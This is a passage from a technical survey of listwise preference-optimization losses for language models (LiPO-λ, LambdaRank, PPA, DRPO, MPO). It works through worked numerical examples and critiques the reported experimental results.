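The f-RPO variants lead on correlation at both model sizes, but the differences are small at 7B. There, PL-DPO is best at finding the top response, and total variation is worse at it than the untrained base model. The gap in the quality of generated answers is much larger. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, total variation won only 55.3% of comparisons with the base model, and PL-DPO won 48.6%.

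These results are a weak test of PL-DPO. Training lasted only about 105 updates (one pass over 1,675 lists in batches of 16), and the methods shared a learning rate and a β of 0.1 even though their gradients differ in size. The win rates are not corrected for length. The ranking measure uses the policy's probabilities, while PL-DPO trains the ratio of those probabilities to the reference model's, so after a short run the reference model's probabilities can still dominate the order.

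## How do LambdaRank weights decide which pairs matter?

A LambdaRank weight is the amount DCG would change if two candidates on a list swapped places. LiPO-λ, the loss that Liu and colleagues recommend, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by this weight, so pairs whose order has a larger effect on DCG count more.

LambdaRank uses these weights because gradient descent can't optimize DCG directly. DCG's gradient is zero except where two scores tie, and there it is undefined.

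### From RankNet to LambdaRank

Microsoft's *RankNet*, a retrospective, traces this line of work to a 2004 project on the company's web search engine. In the resulting paper, *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) trained a neural network, RankNet, on pairs of documents with the logistic loss that DPO later reused. This loss is a smooth stand-in for the number of misordered pairs. They computed NDCG on held-out queries after each pass through the data and kept the network with the highest NDCG, so NDCG affected which network they chose but not the gradient.

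Weighting every pair equally can harm the ranking near the top of the list. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) describes a model that ranks four documents a, c, b, d when the right order is a, b, c, d. Training raises b and lowers c. If b rises so far that it overtakes a, the list still has one misordered pair, but the mistake is now at the top, and DCG may well be lower.

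*Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le) introduced LambdaRank a year after RankNet. Gradient descent needs only the gradient of a loss, not its value, so LambdaRank sorts the documents by their current scores and specifies directly how hard to push each one up or down. The paper calls these pushes λ and compares them to forces between objects. Each pair exerts equal and opposite forces on its two members, so the average score does not drift.

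They didn't derive the formula from theory. They tried ten rules, including spring-like forces and rules that looked only at a document's neighbours in the list, and kept the one that did best on web search validation data. This rule multiplies RankNet's push by the change in NDCG from swapping the two documents:

$$\lambda_{ij} = \sigma(s_j - s_i)\;\big|\Delta\text{NDCG}_{ij}\big|$$

On data from a commercial search engine, a linear LambdaRank model did about as well as a two-layer RankNet when NDCG covered more of the top ten results. On a small set of 400 intranet queries, LambdaRank's lead over RankNet was not statistically significant.

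The pushes LambdaRank applies to documents need not be the gradient of any loss. While the order of the documents stays fixed, they are the gradient of RankNet's loss with a constant weight on each pair, but the weights change whenever two documents swap places. Yue and Burges (2007), in *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures*, therefore tested LambdaRank experimentally and found that it does seem to reach a local optimum of NDCG. As Burges describes it, the test moves the trained parameters a little in random directions and checks whether NDCG falls. If it falls in all 459 directions tried, one can be 99% confident that at most 1% of directions lead to a higher NDCG.

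### What LambdaLoss proved

*The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) later gave a theoretical account of LambdaRank. It describes LambdaRank as a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard procedure that alternates between two steps. LambdaRank sorts the documents by current score, reduces the weighted pair loss while holding that order fixed, and repeats.

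They also worked out which measure the loss bounds. Write G_i for the gain of the candidate at position i, and D_i for log₂(1 + i). The NDCG cost is what the list loses because its candidates cannot all stand first. Wang and colleagues show that

$$\underbrace{\sum_i G_i\Big(1-\frac{1}{D_i}\Big)}_{\text{NDCG cost}} \;\le\; \sum_i G_i \sum_{j<i}\Big|\frac{1}{D_i}-\frac{1}{D_j}\Big| \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{LambdaRank}} + C$$

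where C depends only on the current order. The middle quantity is larger than the NDCG cost because it charges a candidate several times. For a candidate in fourth place, the NDCG cost includes the drop in the discount factor from position 1 to position 4. The middle quantity adds the drops from positions 2 and 3. The right-hand inequality holds because the logistic loss, with logarithms in base 2, is at least 1 for any misordered pair and positive for all others.

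In the running example, without dividing by the best possible DCG, the three quantities are 0.57, 0.64 and 1.02, and C makes up half of the last one. The bound is valid but loose, and it gets looser as the list grows. The last candidate in a list of eight should contribute 0.68 times its gain, but it contributes 1.43 times its gain to the middle quantity.

Wang and colleagues derived a tighter alternative, NDCG-Loss2, whose weights depend on how many places apart two documents are ranked rather than on their individual positions. On one large web search dataset, it raised test NDCG over the top five results from 44.1% to 44.9% in one software library but lowered it from 50.7% to 50.1% in a stronger one. With LambdaRank's settings, it reached 98.7% on the training queries, compared with 64.2% for LambdaRank, a sign of severe overfitting. A mixture of the two weights did best in the stronger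 library, at 51.2%. LiPO-λ uses the original, looser LambdaRank weight.

### Six weights for four candidates

Liu and colleagues apply the LambdaRank weight to the scores s of a language model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau(i))} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau(j))}\right|$$

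The weight Δ is a gain gap, which comes from the labels, times a discount gap, which comes from the positions τ. The positions are those in the model's current order, not the judge's. (They do not state the base of the logarithm, but changing it only multiplies every weight by the same constant.)

In the running example, the model ranks the responses B, A, C, D. The last column of the table gives the weights when only B's score falls, from 0.5 to 0.1, which puts B below A.

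| Pair, better candidate first | Gain gap | Discount gap | Weight | Weight after B falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.350 | 0.369 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| A, C | 0.452 | 0.131 | 0.059 | 0.226 |
| A, D | 0.794 | 0.200 | 0.159 | 0.452 |
| B, C | 0.102 | 0.500 | 0.051 | 0.013 |
| B, D | 0.444 | 0.569 | 0.253 | 0.089 |
| C, D | 0.342 | 0.069 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The A–B weight of 0.129 equals the change in DCG from swapping A and B. The model's order has a DCG of 1.300, and the swap gives the correct order, which has a DCG of 1.429.

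B–D has the largest weight even though the model has that pair in the right order. The weight measures how much a swap would change NDCG, up or down, and only the logistic part of the loss depends on whether the order is wrong. C–D has a tenth of the weight of B–D, mostly because C and D are next to each other at the bottom of the list. NDCG-Loss2 would give C–D the larger weight, 0.126 compared with 0.031 for B–D, so two losses that bound the same measure can weight the same pairs very differently.

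The weighted pushes on the four scores are +0.161 for A, +0.023 for B, −0.036 for C and −0.149 for D. B still rises, as it did with equal weights, and its push grows from 8% to 14% of A's. In this list, the weights make the model slower to correct its only mistake because they also heavily emphasize keeping B above D.

The all-pairs loss treats a wide list, with labels of (0.99, 0.50, 0.01), the same as a narrow one, with labels of (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). LambdaRank weights solve this problem by giving the wide list more weight. If the model ranks both lists correctly, the wide list's three weights add up to about 51 times those of the narrow list.

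### The weights move during training

When B fell below A in the table, the weight of the pair A–D almost tripled, although neither A's score nor D's had changed. A had moved into first place, so swapping it with D would now lower the ranking metric much more. This is why Liu and colleagues call the loss listwise even though its formula is a sum over pairs.

It also makes the loss a poor measure of progress. When B's score falls below A's, the ranking becomes correct, but the total loss jumps from 0.36 to 0.50. This jump also weakens the theoretical account. Wang and colleagues rely on the general proof that EM converges to a local minimum, which requires that no step raise the underlying loss. A small gradient step that moves B from just above A to just below it reduces the loss under the old weights, but raises it once the weights are recomputed for the new order. The evidence that LambdaRank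 converges well is therefore mainly experimental.

At the start of training, every score is 0, so the positions are arbitrary. The A–B weight could be anything from 0.024 to 0.199, depending on how the software breaks the tie. If it breaks ties at random, the discount gaps average out to the same value for every pair, and the first updates depend on the labels alone. If it keeps tied candidates in their dataset order, a dataset sorted from best to worst would make the model's ranking look perfect before any training.

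One training step looks like this:

```
for each prompt x in the batch, with responses y[1..K] and labels ψ[1..K]:
    for k = 1..K:
        s[k] = β * (log π_θ(y[k] | x) - log π_ref(y[k] | x))
    τ = position of each response when sorted by s, highest first
    loss[x] = 0
    for each pair (i, j) with ψ[i] > ψ[j]:
        gain_gap     = 2^ψ[i] - 2^ψ[j]
        discount_gap = | 1/log2(1 + τ[i]) - 1/log2(1 + τ[j]) |
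        weight       = constant(gain_gap * discount_gap)   # no gradient
        loss[x]     += weight * log(1 + exp(-(s[i] - s[j])))
update θ to reduce the mean of loss[x] over the batch
```

The LambdaRank loss differs from the all-pairs loss only in its weights. In Rax, the open-source library that Liu and colleagues used, the pairwise logistic loss accepts an optional function that computes the weights, according to Rax's *Ranking Losses* documentation. Without that function, it gives the all-pairs loss.

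Looping over pairs adds little computation. A list of eight has up to 28 pairs, but the language model processes only eight responses, and the rest is arithmetic on eight numbers. Burges and colleagues used the same idea to speed up RankNet. They added up the gradient contributions from all of a document's pairs before updating the network, which made training about five times faster for a linear model and eight times faster for a two-layer one.

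### How the labels set the gain

The gain gap is only as good as the labels used to compute it. In the main experiments, the labels come from a reward model that reads a prompt and two responses, marked A and B, and outputs one of those letters. The probability it gives to "A" is the first response's estimated chance of winning. Its developers randomly swapped the two responses in the training data so that it would not learn to favour a position. A response's label is its average chance of winning against every response on the list, including itself. If the two chances in each comparison add up to one, the labels on every list average exactly 0.5, however good the responses are.

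These labels also make the loss depend on the reward model's confidence. With just two responses, the discount gap is always 0.369, so LiPO-λ is DPO with each pair weighted by its gain gap. If the reward model gives the better response a 95% chance of winning, the labels are 0.725 and 0.275. At 55%, they are 0.525 and 0.475, and the weight is only a ninth as large. This is sensible if the probabilities are well calibrated, since at 55% either response is almost equally likely to win.

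When labels are made from human ranks, each comparison counts only as a win or a loss, so the labels don't reflect how confident the annotator was. With three responses, the gain gap is always 0.37 between the top two and 0.29 between the bottom two, so nearly all the variation in the weights comes from the positions. With two responses, every pair has the same weight, and the loss is the same as DPO's up to a constant factor.

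In LiPO-λ, a small weight slows training on a pair but doesn't limit how far apart the scores can move. Even for labels of 0.51 and 0.49, the loss keeps falling as the first response's score rises further above the second's. RankNet's original loss could set a limit, because it allowed a target probability that one response ranks above the other. With a target of 60%, the ideal score difference is log 1.5, or about 0.41, and training reduces any larger difference.

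### Do both factors help?

Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of the weight on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue. They compared the full weight with three simpler versions: the same weight for every pair (which gives the all-pairs loss), a constant in place of the gain gap, and a constant in place of the discount gap. The full weight worked best on both datasets.

The earlier table shows the weights each version gives in the running example. With a constant gain gap, the weights are the discount gaps, so B–C gets 0.500, the second-largest weight, although the judge scored B and C almost equally. With a constant discount gap, the weights are the gain gaps, so C–D gets nearly as much weight as A–B. Multiplying the two factors reduces the weight of any pair with a small gain gap or a small discount gap.

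The ablation supports using both labels and positions, at least for these two tasks and with labels from a reward model. It doesn't show that 2^ψ − 1 is the right gain or that the logarithm is the right discount. The choice of gain probably matters little, since 2^ψ − 1 is close to a straight line for labels between 0 and 1, but the choice of discount is more questionable.

### Does a discount for search results suit a chatbot?

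Burges and colleagues chose NDCG for web search partly because it can be limited to the number of results shown on the page. A chatbot's user sees only one response, so it isn't obvious why second place should get 63% as much weight as first.

The positions also come from s, which compares the policy with the reference, so they don't show which responses the policy is most likely to write. With β = 0.05, B's lead of 0.3 over A means that the policy has raised B's probability about 400 times as much as A's. But if the reference was 1,000 times as likely to write A as B, the policy still writes A about 2.5 times as often. Gaps of that size are common between long responses, whose probabilities are products of hundreds of factors. LiPO-λ would put B first and discount A, although users would see A more often. If the aim is a better average response, a candidate's importance should depend on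 its probability under the policy, which the discount doesn't reflect.

The best defence of these weights is that the discount emphasises the top of the list, which a model that gives one answer needs to get right. The order of the seventh and eighth candidates is hard to judge and has little effect on a good policy's output. The weights can still penalise bad answers. In the running example, D is pushed down almost as hard as A is pushed up, because its comparisons with A and B have large weights, even though its comparison with C does not. Burges and colleagues also argue that a model with limited capacity should use a little of it to move a good document from second place to first before using a lot to move another up from the bottom.

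Taken literally, though, the argument from a single answer calls for a steeper discount. If only first place counted, a pair would have weight only if one of its members were currently ranked first, so the three pairs without B in the example would drop out. The push on B would change from +0.023 to −0.025, so the loss would lower B, which the model overrates, instead of raising it. But A would no longer gain anything from its comparisons with C and D, and half of the judge's information would go unused at that step.

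LambdaRank is easy to adapt to measures other than NDCG. Burges notes that the change in another measure can replace the change in NDCG. Measures that are cut off after the first few places need more care. In *On Optimizing Top-K Metrics for Neural Ranking Models*, Jagerman, Qin and colleagues (2022) call the original LambdaLoss method for these measures an unsound heuristic and derive replacements.

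The logarithmic discount looks like a useful heuristic that alignment researchers borrowed from search, with no separate justification for a model that gives one answer. Liu and colleagues compared it only with no discount. Their result is evidence that positions carry useful information, but a steeper discount, or one based on the policy's own probabilities, might work better.

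## Can a model be trained directly on a ranking metric?

LambdaRank gets around NDCG's lack of a useful gradient by reweighting pairs. The alternative is to replace sorting with a smooth approximation, so that NDCG itself has a gradient. *NeuralNDCG* (Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski, 2021) did this for search and recommendation. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) applied the NeuralNDCG loss to language models, and the method was later renamed Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA). *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) introduced a second method, Direct Ranking Preference Optimization (DRPO), which smooths the sorting differently and also changes the score.

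### A soft permutation matrix

A permutation matrix P records a ranking as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each position and a column for each candidate. If g is the list of gains, then Pg is the same list in ranked order, and

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{(Pg)_i}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

where N is the highest possible DCG. Only P jumps when two candidates swap places, so smoothing P is enough to smooth NDCG.

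PPA takes its smooth matrix from NeuralSort, a method that Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, derived from an exact formula for sorting. The candidate at position i is the one with the largest value of (K + 1 − 2i)s_j − Σ_k|s_j − s_k|. The first term favours high scores near the top of the list and low scores near the bottom. The second favours candidates whose scores are close to the others, so for the middle position of an odd-length list the formula picks the median. NeuralSort replaces "the largest" with a softmax:

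$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(K+1-2i)\,s_j - \sum_k |s_j - s_k|}{T}\right)$$

Each row now divides one position among all the candidates, and the temperature T sets how evenly. Grover and colleagues prove that at any positive temperature the candidate that belongs in each position gets the largest share of it, and that each share approaches 0 or 1 as T falls to zero, provided no scores are tied.

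In the running example, the values for first place are −0.4 for A, −0.1 for B, −1.0 for C and −2.5 for D. At T = 1, the softmax turns these into shares of 0.33, 0.45, 0.18 and 0.04.

The rows add up to one, but the columns need not. Here the columns for A and C add up to 1.14 and those for B and D to 0.86, so A's gain counts 1.14 times. The smoothed NDCG comes out at 0.930, higher than the true value of 0.910. PPA therefore applies Sinkhorn scaling, which rescales the rows and columns in turn until both add up to one:

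| Position | A | B | C | D | Blended gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.579 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.537 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.314 |

Second place is now a nearly equal blend of A and B. Applying the usual discounts to the blended gains gives a smoothed NDCG of 0.890. PPA's loss is the negative of this number.

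*SoftSort* (2020) proposes a simpler relaxation and says that columns adding up to one are not central to soft sorting. That is reasonable if only the order matters, but NDCG adds up gains, so each gain should count once. When Zhao and colleagues removed the scaling, PPA's win rate fell from 64.3% to 57.3%.

### What the temperature does

The next table gives the example's smoothed NDCG at four temperatures and its gradient with respect to the scores of A and B.

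| Temperature | A's share of first place | Smoothed NDCG | Push on A | Push on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.910 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.908 | +0.083 | −0.039 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.890 | +0.096 | −0.012 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.844 | +0.013 | +0.001 |

At T = 0.01 the approximation is nearly perfect, but the gradient has vanished, so the loss is useless for training. At T = 10 every position is an almost even mixture of the four candidates, so the smoothed NDCG is close to 0.837 whatever order the model produces. The gradient then depends almost entirely on the labels, and B's wrong position hardly affects the loss. At values of T in between, PPA lowers B's score, while the all-pairs loss, PL-DPO and LiPO-λ all raise it.

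At the start of training, every score is 0 and every share is 0.25. Each candidate's push is then proportional to its gain minus the average gain on the list. At T = 1, the pushes are +0.128 for A, +0.016 for B, −0.017 for C and −0.127 for D.

With two responses, PPA's loss reduces to a constant minus a multiple of σ((s_w − s_l)/T), whereas DPO uses the logarithm of the same sigmoid. Without the logarithm, the gradient shrinks toward zero on pairs that are far out of order, which has the same advantage and drawback as in the Mallows-RMJ loss.

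Zhao and colleagues found that performance tended to decline as the approximation became more accurate. They suggest this is because NDCG has flat stretches where training stops, and because forcing an order on several good responses with similar labels can make some of them less likely.

The PPA experiments with β also test temperature. The scores are proportional to β, and the loss uses them only after dividing by T, so the loss depends on β and T only through their ratio. Running PPA with β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 at T = 1 is therefore equivalent to fixing β at 0.1 and setting T to 10, 2, 1 and 0.2. The win rates were 59.6%, 63.9%, 64.3% and 58.4%, so the highest and lowest temperatures gave win rates 4.7 and 5.9 points below the best.

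### How well PPA works

Zhao and colleagues built their training data from about 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, combining its four responses per prompt with five from a Llama-3-8B model. They scored all nine with the reward model ArmoRM and kept eight: the best two, the worst two and four drawn at random from the rest. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, the published version, adds Llama-3.1-8B to the original two models, Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B. The table shows the percentage of the time each trained model beat its starting point, according to a second reward model (RM) and to GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval (AE).

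| Loss | Qwen, RM | Qwen, AE | Mistral, RM | Mistral, AE | Llama, RM | Llama, AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 60.8 | 58.0 | 71.9 | 74.8 | | |
| All pairs | 63.8 | 57.2 | 85.3 | 82.8 | 73.0 | 59.6 |
| PL-DPO | 63.0 | 57.1 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 72.5 | 59.8 |
| LiPO-λ | 62.3 | 58.7 | 85.1 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 60.4 |
| ApproxNDCG | 61.5 | 58.2 | 82.0 | 85.8 | | |
| PPA | 64.3 | 61.6 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 74.3 | 61.3 |

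PPA leads in five of the six columns. The exception is Arena-Hard with Llama, where the all-pairs loss beat it 61.6% to 60.2%. PPA's leads are usually small, and on AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts, sampling error alone is between one and two points. The paper also lists a baseline called RankNet without giving its formula. If this is the standard RankNet loss, it should match the all-pairs loss, yet on AlpacaEval with Mistral it scored 86.9%, four points higher and almost level with PPA.

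Human raters also compared 300 pairs of answers across three match-ups. They preferred PPA's answer 68% of the time against the starting model, 55% against DPO and 54% against LiPO-λ. If each match-up had about 100 pairs, the last two results are within one standard error of an even split.

ApproxNDCG, the other smooth metric in the table, keeps the gains unchanged and smooths the positions. It estimates candidate j's position as 1 plus the sum of the sigmoids σ(α(s_i − s_j)) over all rivals i. Zhao and colleagues used α = 25, which gives the sigmoid a slope of 6.25 for tied scores but only 0.014 for a gap of 0.3, the gap between A and B. They name vanishing gradients as one likely reason for ApproxNDCG's weaker results.

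PPA improved with longer lists. On Qwen, its win rates as judged by the reward model were 61.9%, 62.9%, 64.0% and 64.3% for lists of 2, 4, 6 and 8 responses. Computing NDCG over only the top four positions of an eight-response list lowered the win rate to 61.9%. Using the label itself as the gain, instead of 2^ψ − 1, changed the win rate by less than a percentage point.

Smooth sorting adds little to training time. It takes 37 milliseconds per list, about 50 times slower than comparing pairs, because it uses fifty rounds of Sinkhorn scaling, but running the language model takes far longer. Training Mistral took 11.7 hours with PPA and 12.6 hours with the all-pairs loss.

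*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* reports that PPA corrected more of the reference model's misordered pairs than DPO did, and gives a proof that NDCG-based training should do so. The proof is incomplete because it assumes that NDCG training moves pairs in the right direction more reliably than DPO but by smaller amounts, which may be too small to correct a badly misordered pair. Suppose the reference model's log-odds between the better and the worse response have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If NDCG training adds 0.1 to the log-odds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and DPO adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the assumptions hold. But NDCG training then corrects about 8% of the misordered pairs, while DPO corrects about 58%.

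### DRPO's sorting network

DRPO sorts with an odd-even sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons between neighbours. The first layer compares positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on. The second compares 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. The layers alternate, and K of them are enough to sort K candidates. An ordinary network swaps two neighbours if they are in the wrong order. DRPO swaps them partially, by a fraction h(x) that depends on how far the lower one's score exceeds the upper one's:

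$$h(x) = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{1}{16\alpha x} & \alpha x < -0.25 \\[4pt] \alpha x + 0.5 & -0.25 \le \alpha x \le 0.25 \\[4pt] 1 - \dfrac{1}{16\alpha x} & \alpha x > 0.25 \end{cases}$$

The steepness α acts as an inverse temperature. This example uses α = 1 and the four candidates' DPO scores, starting in the order A, B, C, D. In the first layer, B is 0.3 ahead of A, so h = 0.79, and first place becomes 79% B and 21% A. After all four layers, first place is 63% B and 32% A, and second place is 45% A and 27% B. Every partial swap preserves the row and column totals, so the final matrix needs no Sinkhorn scaling. DRPO averages the labels, weighted by these shares, to get 0.69, 0.67, 0.48 and 0.27. The NDCG computed from these averages is 0.886, close to PPA's 0.890.

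The function h also flattens out more slowly than a sigmoid. If both have a slope of 0.25 at zero, h's gradient at a gap of 10 is about 55 times the sigmoid's, so a single comparison can still correct a large mistake.

### A score without a reference model

DRPO's other change is to the score:

$$u(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + m\,q(y) - b\,V_{q(y)}$$

The first term is the response's average log-probability per token. The response's rank according to the labels is q(y), counting from 0 for the best. The margin m is fixed, and V_q is a running average of the first term for past responses of rank q. The weight b is 1 by default.

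Adding m for every rank raises the scores of worse responses, so a response has to score at least m above the next one down before the network ranks it higher. The running averages increase the required gap further. With b = 1, they subtract the usual past gap between the two ranks from the current one, so the policy has to widen the gap.

Zhou and colleagues replaced DPO's score because a response can have a high log-ratio to the reference model and still be unlikely under the policy. Their score follows the policy's own probabilities, and its magnitude does not grow with response length. With this score, however, nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point, and DPO's derivation from the RLHF objective no longer applies.

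### Which part of DRPO helps?

Zhou and colleagues ran their main tests on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. For each prompt, they added six sampled responses to the two in the dataset and labeled all eight with a reward model. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the responses people had preferred.

| Method | Win rate, Qwen1.5-0.5B | Win rate, Qwen1.5-1.8B |
|---|---|---|
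| DPO, pairs | 28.3% | 47.6% |
| All pairs | 33.9% | 56.2% |
| PL-DPO | 35.7% | 55.1% |
| LiPO-λ | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| PiRank | 26.1% | 50.7% |
| PiRank with DRPO's score | 42.4% | 66.6% |
| DRPO with DPO's score | 38.3% | |
| DRPO | 42.8% | 69.1% |

DRPO beats LiPO-λ by six to seven points, but the two methods use different scores. With DPO's score, DRPO's lead on the smaller model shrinks to 2.7 points, less than the reported margins of 3.4 and 4.3. PiRank, an earlier smooth ranking loss based on NeuralSort, gains 16 points from the new score and nearly matches DRPO. So the score seems to matter at least as much as the sorting network. The paper doesn't test LiPO-λ with the new score, so it remains unclear how much the smooth metric adds.

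The smooth metric beats a simpler use of the same network, which trains the soft matrix to match the correct permutation by cross-entropy, with no discounts. The simpler method reached 33.1% with DRPO's score and 29.0% with DPO's.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the list size from 2 to 8 on the smaller model, and DRPO almost always performed best. The listwise methods beat DPO even with two responses, so their advantage doesn't come only from longer lists.

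When Mistral-7B was trained on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, DRPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.3% for LiPO-λ and 15.1% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, DRPO scored 7.3 and LiPO-λ scored 7.4. With a model that takes images, DRPO led on three benchmarks, including MM-Bench, where it beat LiPO-λ by 1.6 points.

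Both methods offer some evidence on whether NDCG's logarithmic discount suits alignment. In PPA, the logarithm did best, at 64.3%, while steeper discounts of 1/i and 1/i² gave 62.8% and 62.5%. In DRPO, four discounts gave between 40.4% and 43.4%, with margins of about five points. Neither result suggests that a steeper discount would suit a model that gives only one answer.

### High NDCG for poor orders

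When labels are close together, NDCG stays high even for a bad ranking. Zhou and colleagues show a list of eight responses to a question about card tricks, with labels of 0.84, 0.65, 0.61, 0.56, 0.47, 0.39, 0.26 and 0.19. Ranking them in reverse order gives an NDCG of 0.70, and a random order averages 0.84. An NDCG of 0.92 on this list is therefore only halfway between the random average and a perfect score of 1.

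Dense labels also weaken the training signal, as they do for LiPO-λ, because the gradient depends on the differences between gains.

Zhou and colleagues defend NDCG as a target by showing that it rises with the win rate during training, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.84 for the two Qwen models. But ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, correlates with the win rate almost as strongly, at 0.95 and 0.81, and with NDCG at 0.98 or more. Each correlation comes from successive checkpoints of a single run, in which most measures improve together, so these results give little reason to prefer NDCG to ranking accuracy.

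## What if responses are tied, only roughly sorted, or ranked wrongly?

PL-DPO needs a complete ranking, but many labels don't provide one. For example, a program that checks final answers to math problems only sorts responses into right and wrong. If three of eight responses are right, 3! × 5! = 720 complete rankings fit the labels equally well. Software that sorts the responses by label still returns one of these rankings, often the one that keeps tied responses in dataset order.

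PL-DPO then trains on this accidental order as if a judge had chosen it. With every score at 0, it pushes the eight responses like this:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Push | +0.88 | +0.73 | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.12 | −0.22 | −0.72 | −1.72 |

Training raises the scores of two wrong answers because they happen to be ranked above the three other wrong ones. The initial loss is log 8! = 10.6. Separating the right answers from the wrong ones accounts for log 56 = 4.0 of this, and ordering the answers within each group accounts for the other 6.6.

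Breaking ties at random helps on average, giving each right answer a mean push of +0.72 and each wrong one −0.43. But any single update still contains the noise, and if the dataset stores one random order, every pass over the data repeats it.

Ties are a problem for losses based on the probability of a complete ranking, but other losses can handle them. The all-pairs loss skips tied pairs, LiPO-λ gives them zero weight because their gain gap is zero, and the softmax loss gives tied responses equal targets.

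### Good responses against bad ones

A judge who can't rank a list may still be able to split it into acceptable and unacceptable responses. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, train on that split directly. Their method, MPO, imagines drawing one response from the list with probability proportional to e^s, and maximises the chance that it comes from the good set G:

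$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in G} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

With a single good response this is the single-best loss, and with one good and one bad response it is DPO.

If the labels are numbers, the method splits each list at its mean label. In the running example the mean is 0.525, so A and B count as good and C and D as bad. The split is crude here because it separates B from C, whose labels differ by only 0.1, but groups B with A, whose label is 0.3 higher.

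The good responses hold 2.87 of the total weight of 4.61, so the probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. The pushes are +0.16 for A, +0.22 for B, −0.22 for C and −0.16 for D. B rises faster than A, although A is better, because the good responses share the upward push in proportion to e^s, which favours whichever already scores higher. One high-scoring good response is enough to make the MPO loss small, whatever the other good responses score. If B's score rose to 5 and the other three stayed the same, the loss would fall to 0.01 and A would get almost no push.

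Gupta and colleagues also propose a weighted version, W-MPO, which uses the sizes of the labels. It adds a bonus to each score before computing the loss:

$$s_i' = s_i + \alpha\,\big|\psi_i - \bar\psi\big|$$

where ψ̄ is the list's mean label and α sets the strength of the bonus. Responses far from the mean get the largest bonus, whether they are very good or very bad. The purpose is to concentrate training on these outliers and make noise near the middle matter less. With α = 1, the bonuses in the example are 0.375 for A, 0.075 for B, 0.025 for C and 0.425 for D. A and B now get the same push of +0.19, and D's push of −0.20 overtakes C's −0.18.

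When a group has a single outlier, W-MPO's bonus strengthens training on a bad outlier but weakens it on a good one. In a list with one excellent response and three mediocre ones, labelled 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the excellent response gets the largest bonus. This makes the model look as if it already prefers that response, so the upward push on it at the start of training drops from 0.75 without the bonus to 0.69 with it. For one terrible response among three decent ones, the bonus strengthens the downward push, as intended.

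Five of the same researchers also developed SWEPO (simultaneous weighted preference optimization), a closely related method. *CARMO* (2024), a paper on reward models that uses SWEPO as a baseline, describes it as having the same elements: several good and bad responses per prompt, weights based on scores from an external model, and a contrast between the two groups.

Gupta and colleagues report that MPO improves the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by up to about 17.5% over the best earlier method. They argue that splitting a list requires less from the reward model than ranking it fully or scoring it accurately. That is plausible for responses far from the mean, but a small error can put a response near the mean on the wrong side, and MPO then pushes it in the wrong direction.

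### Adding up every order that fits

Under MPO, only the first response picked has to be good. A stricter reading of the split requires every good response to rank above every bad one. The PL probability of this is a sum over the k! possible orders of the k good responses, as with unordered clicks. The order of the bad responses does not affect it.

*Mult-DPO* gives an equivalent sum with 2^k terms. It rests on a known way to simulate the PL model: give each candidate a random arrival time from an exponential distribution with rate e^s, and rank the candidates by arrival. The good set wins if all its members arrive before the first bad response. Writing W_B for the total weight of the bad responses, the probability is

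$$P(G \succ B) = \sum_{S \subseteq G} (-1)^{|S|}\, \frac{W_B}{W_B + \sum_{i \in S} e^{s_i}}$$

For A and B against C and D, this is 1 − 0.588 − 0.514 + 0.378 = 0.276, the same result as adding the probabilities of the two orders of A and B.

This greatly reduces the computation, but the number of terms still doubles with every good response. Twenty clicked films require about a million terms per user. In a list of eight responses, k is at most seven, so the sum has at most 128 simple terms. Computing them is trivial next to running a language model on eight answers, although the alternating signs can cause rounding errors when the probability is tiny. The amount of computation is therefore a serious obstacle in recommender systems, where *Mult-DPO* applies the idea, but a weak reason to avoid the exact sum in alignment.

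The multinomial substitute works by drawing k candidates with replacement and asking how likely it is that each good one comes up exactly once:

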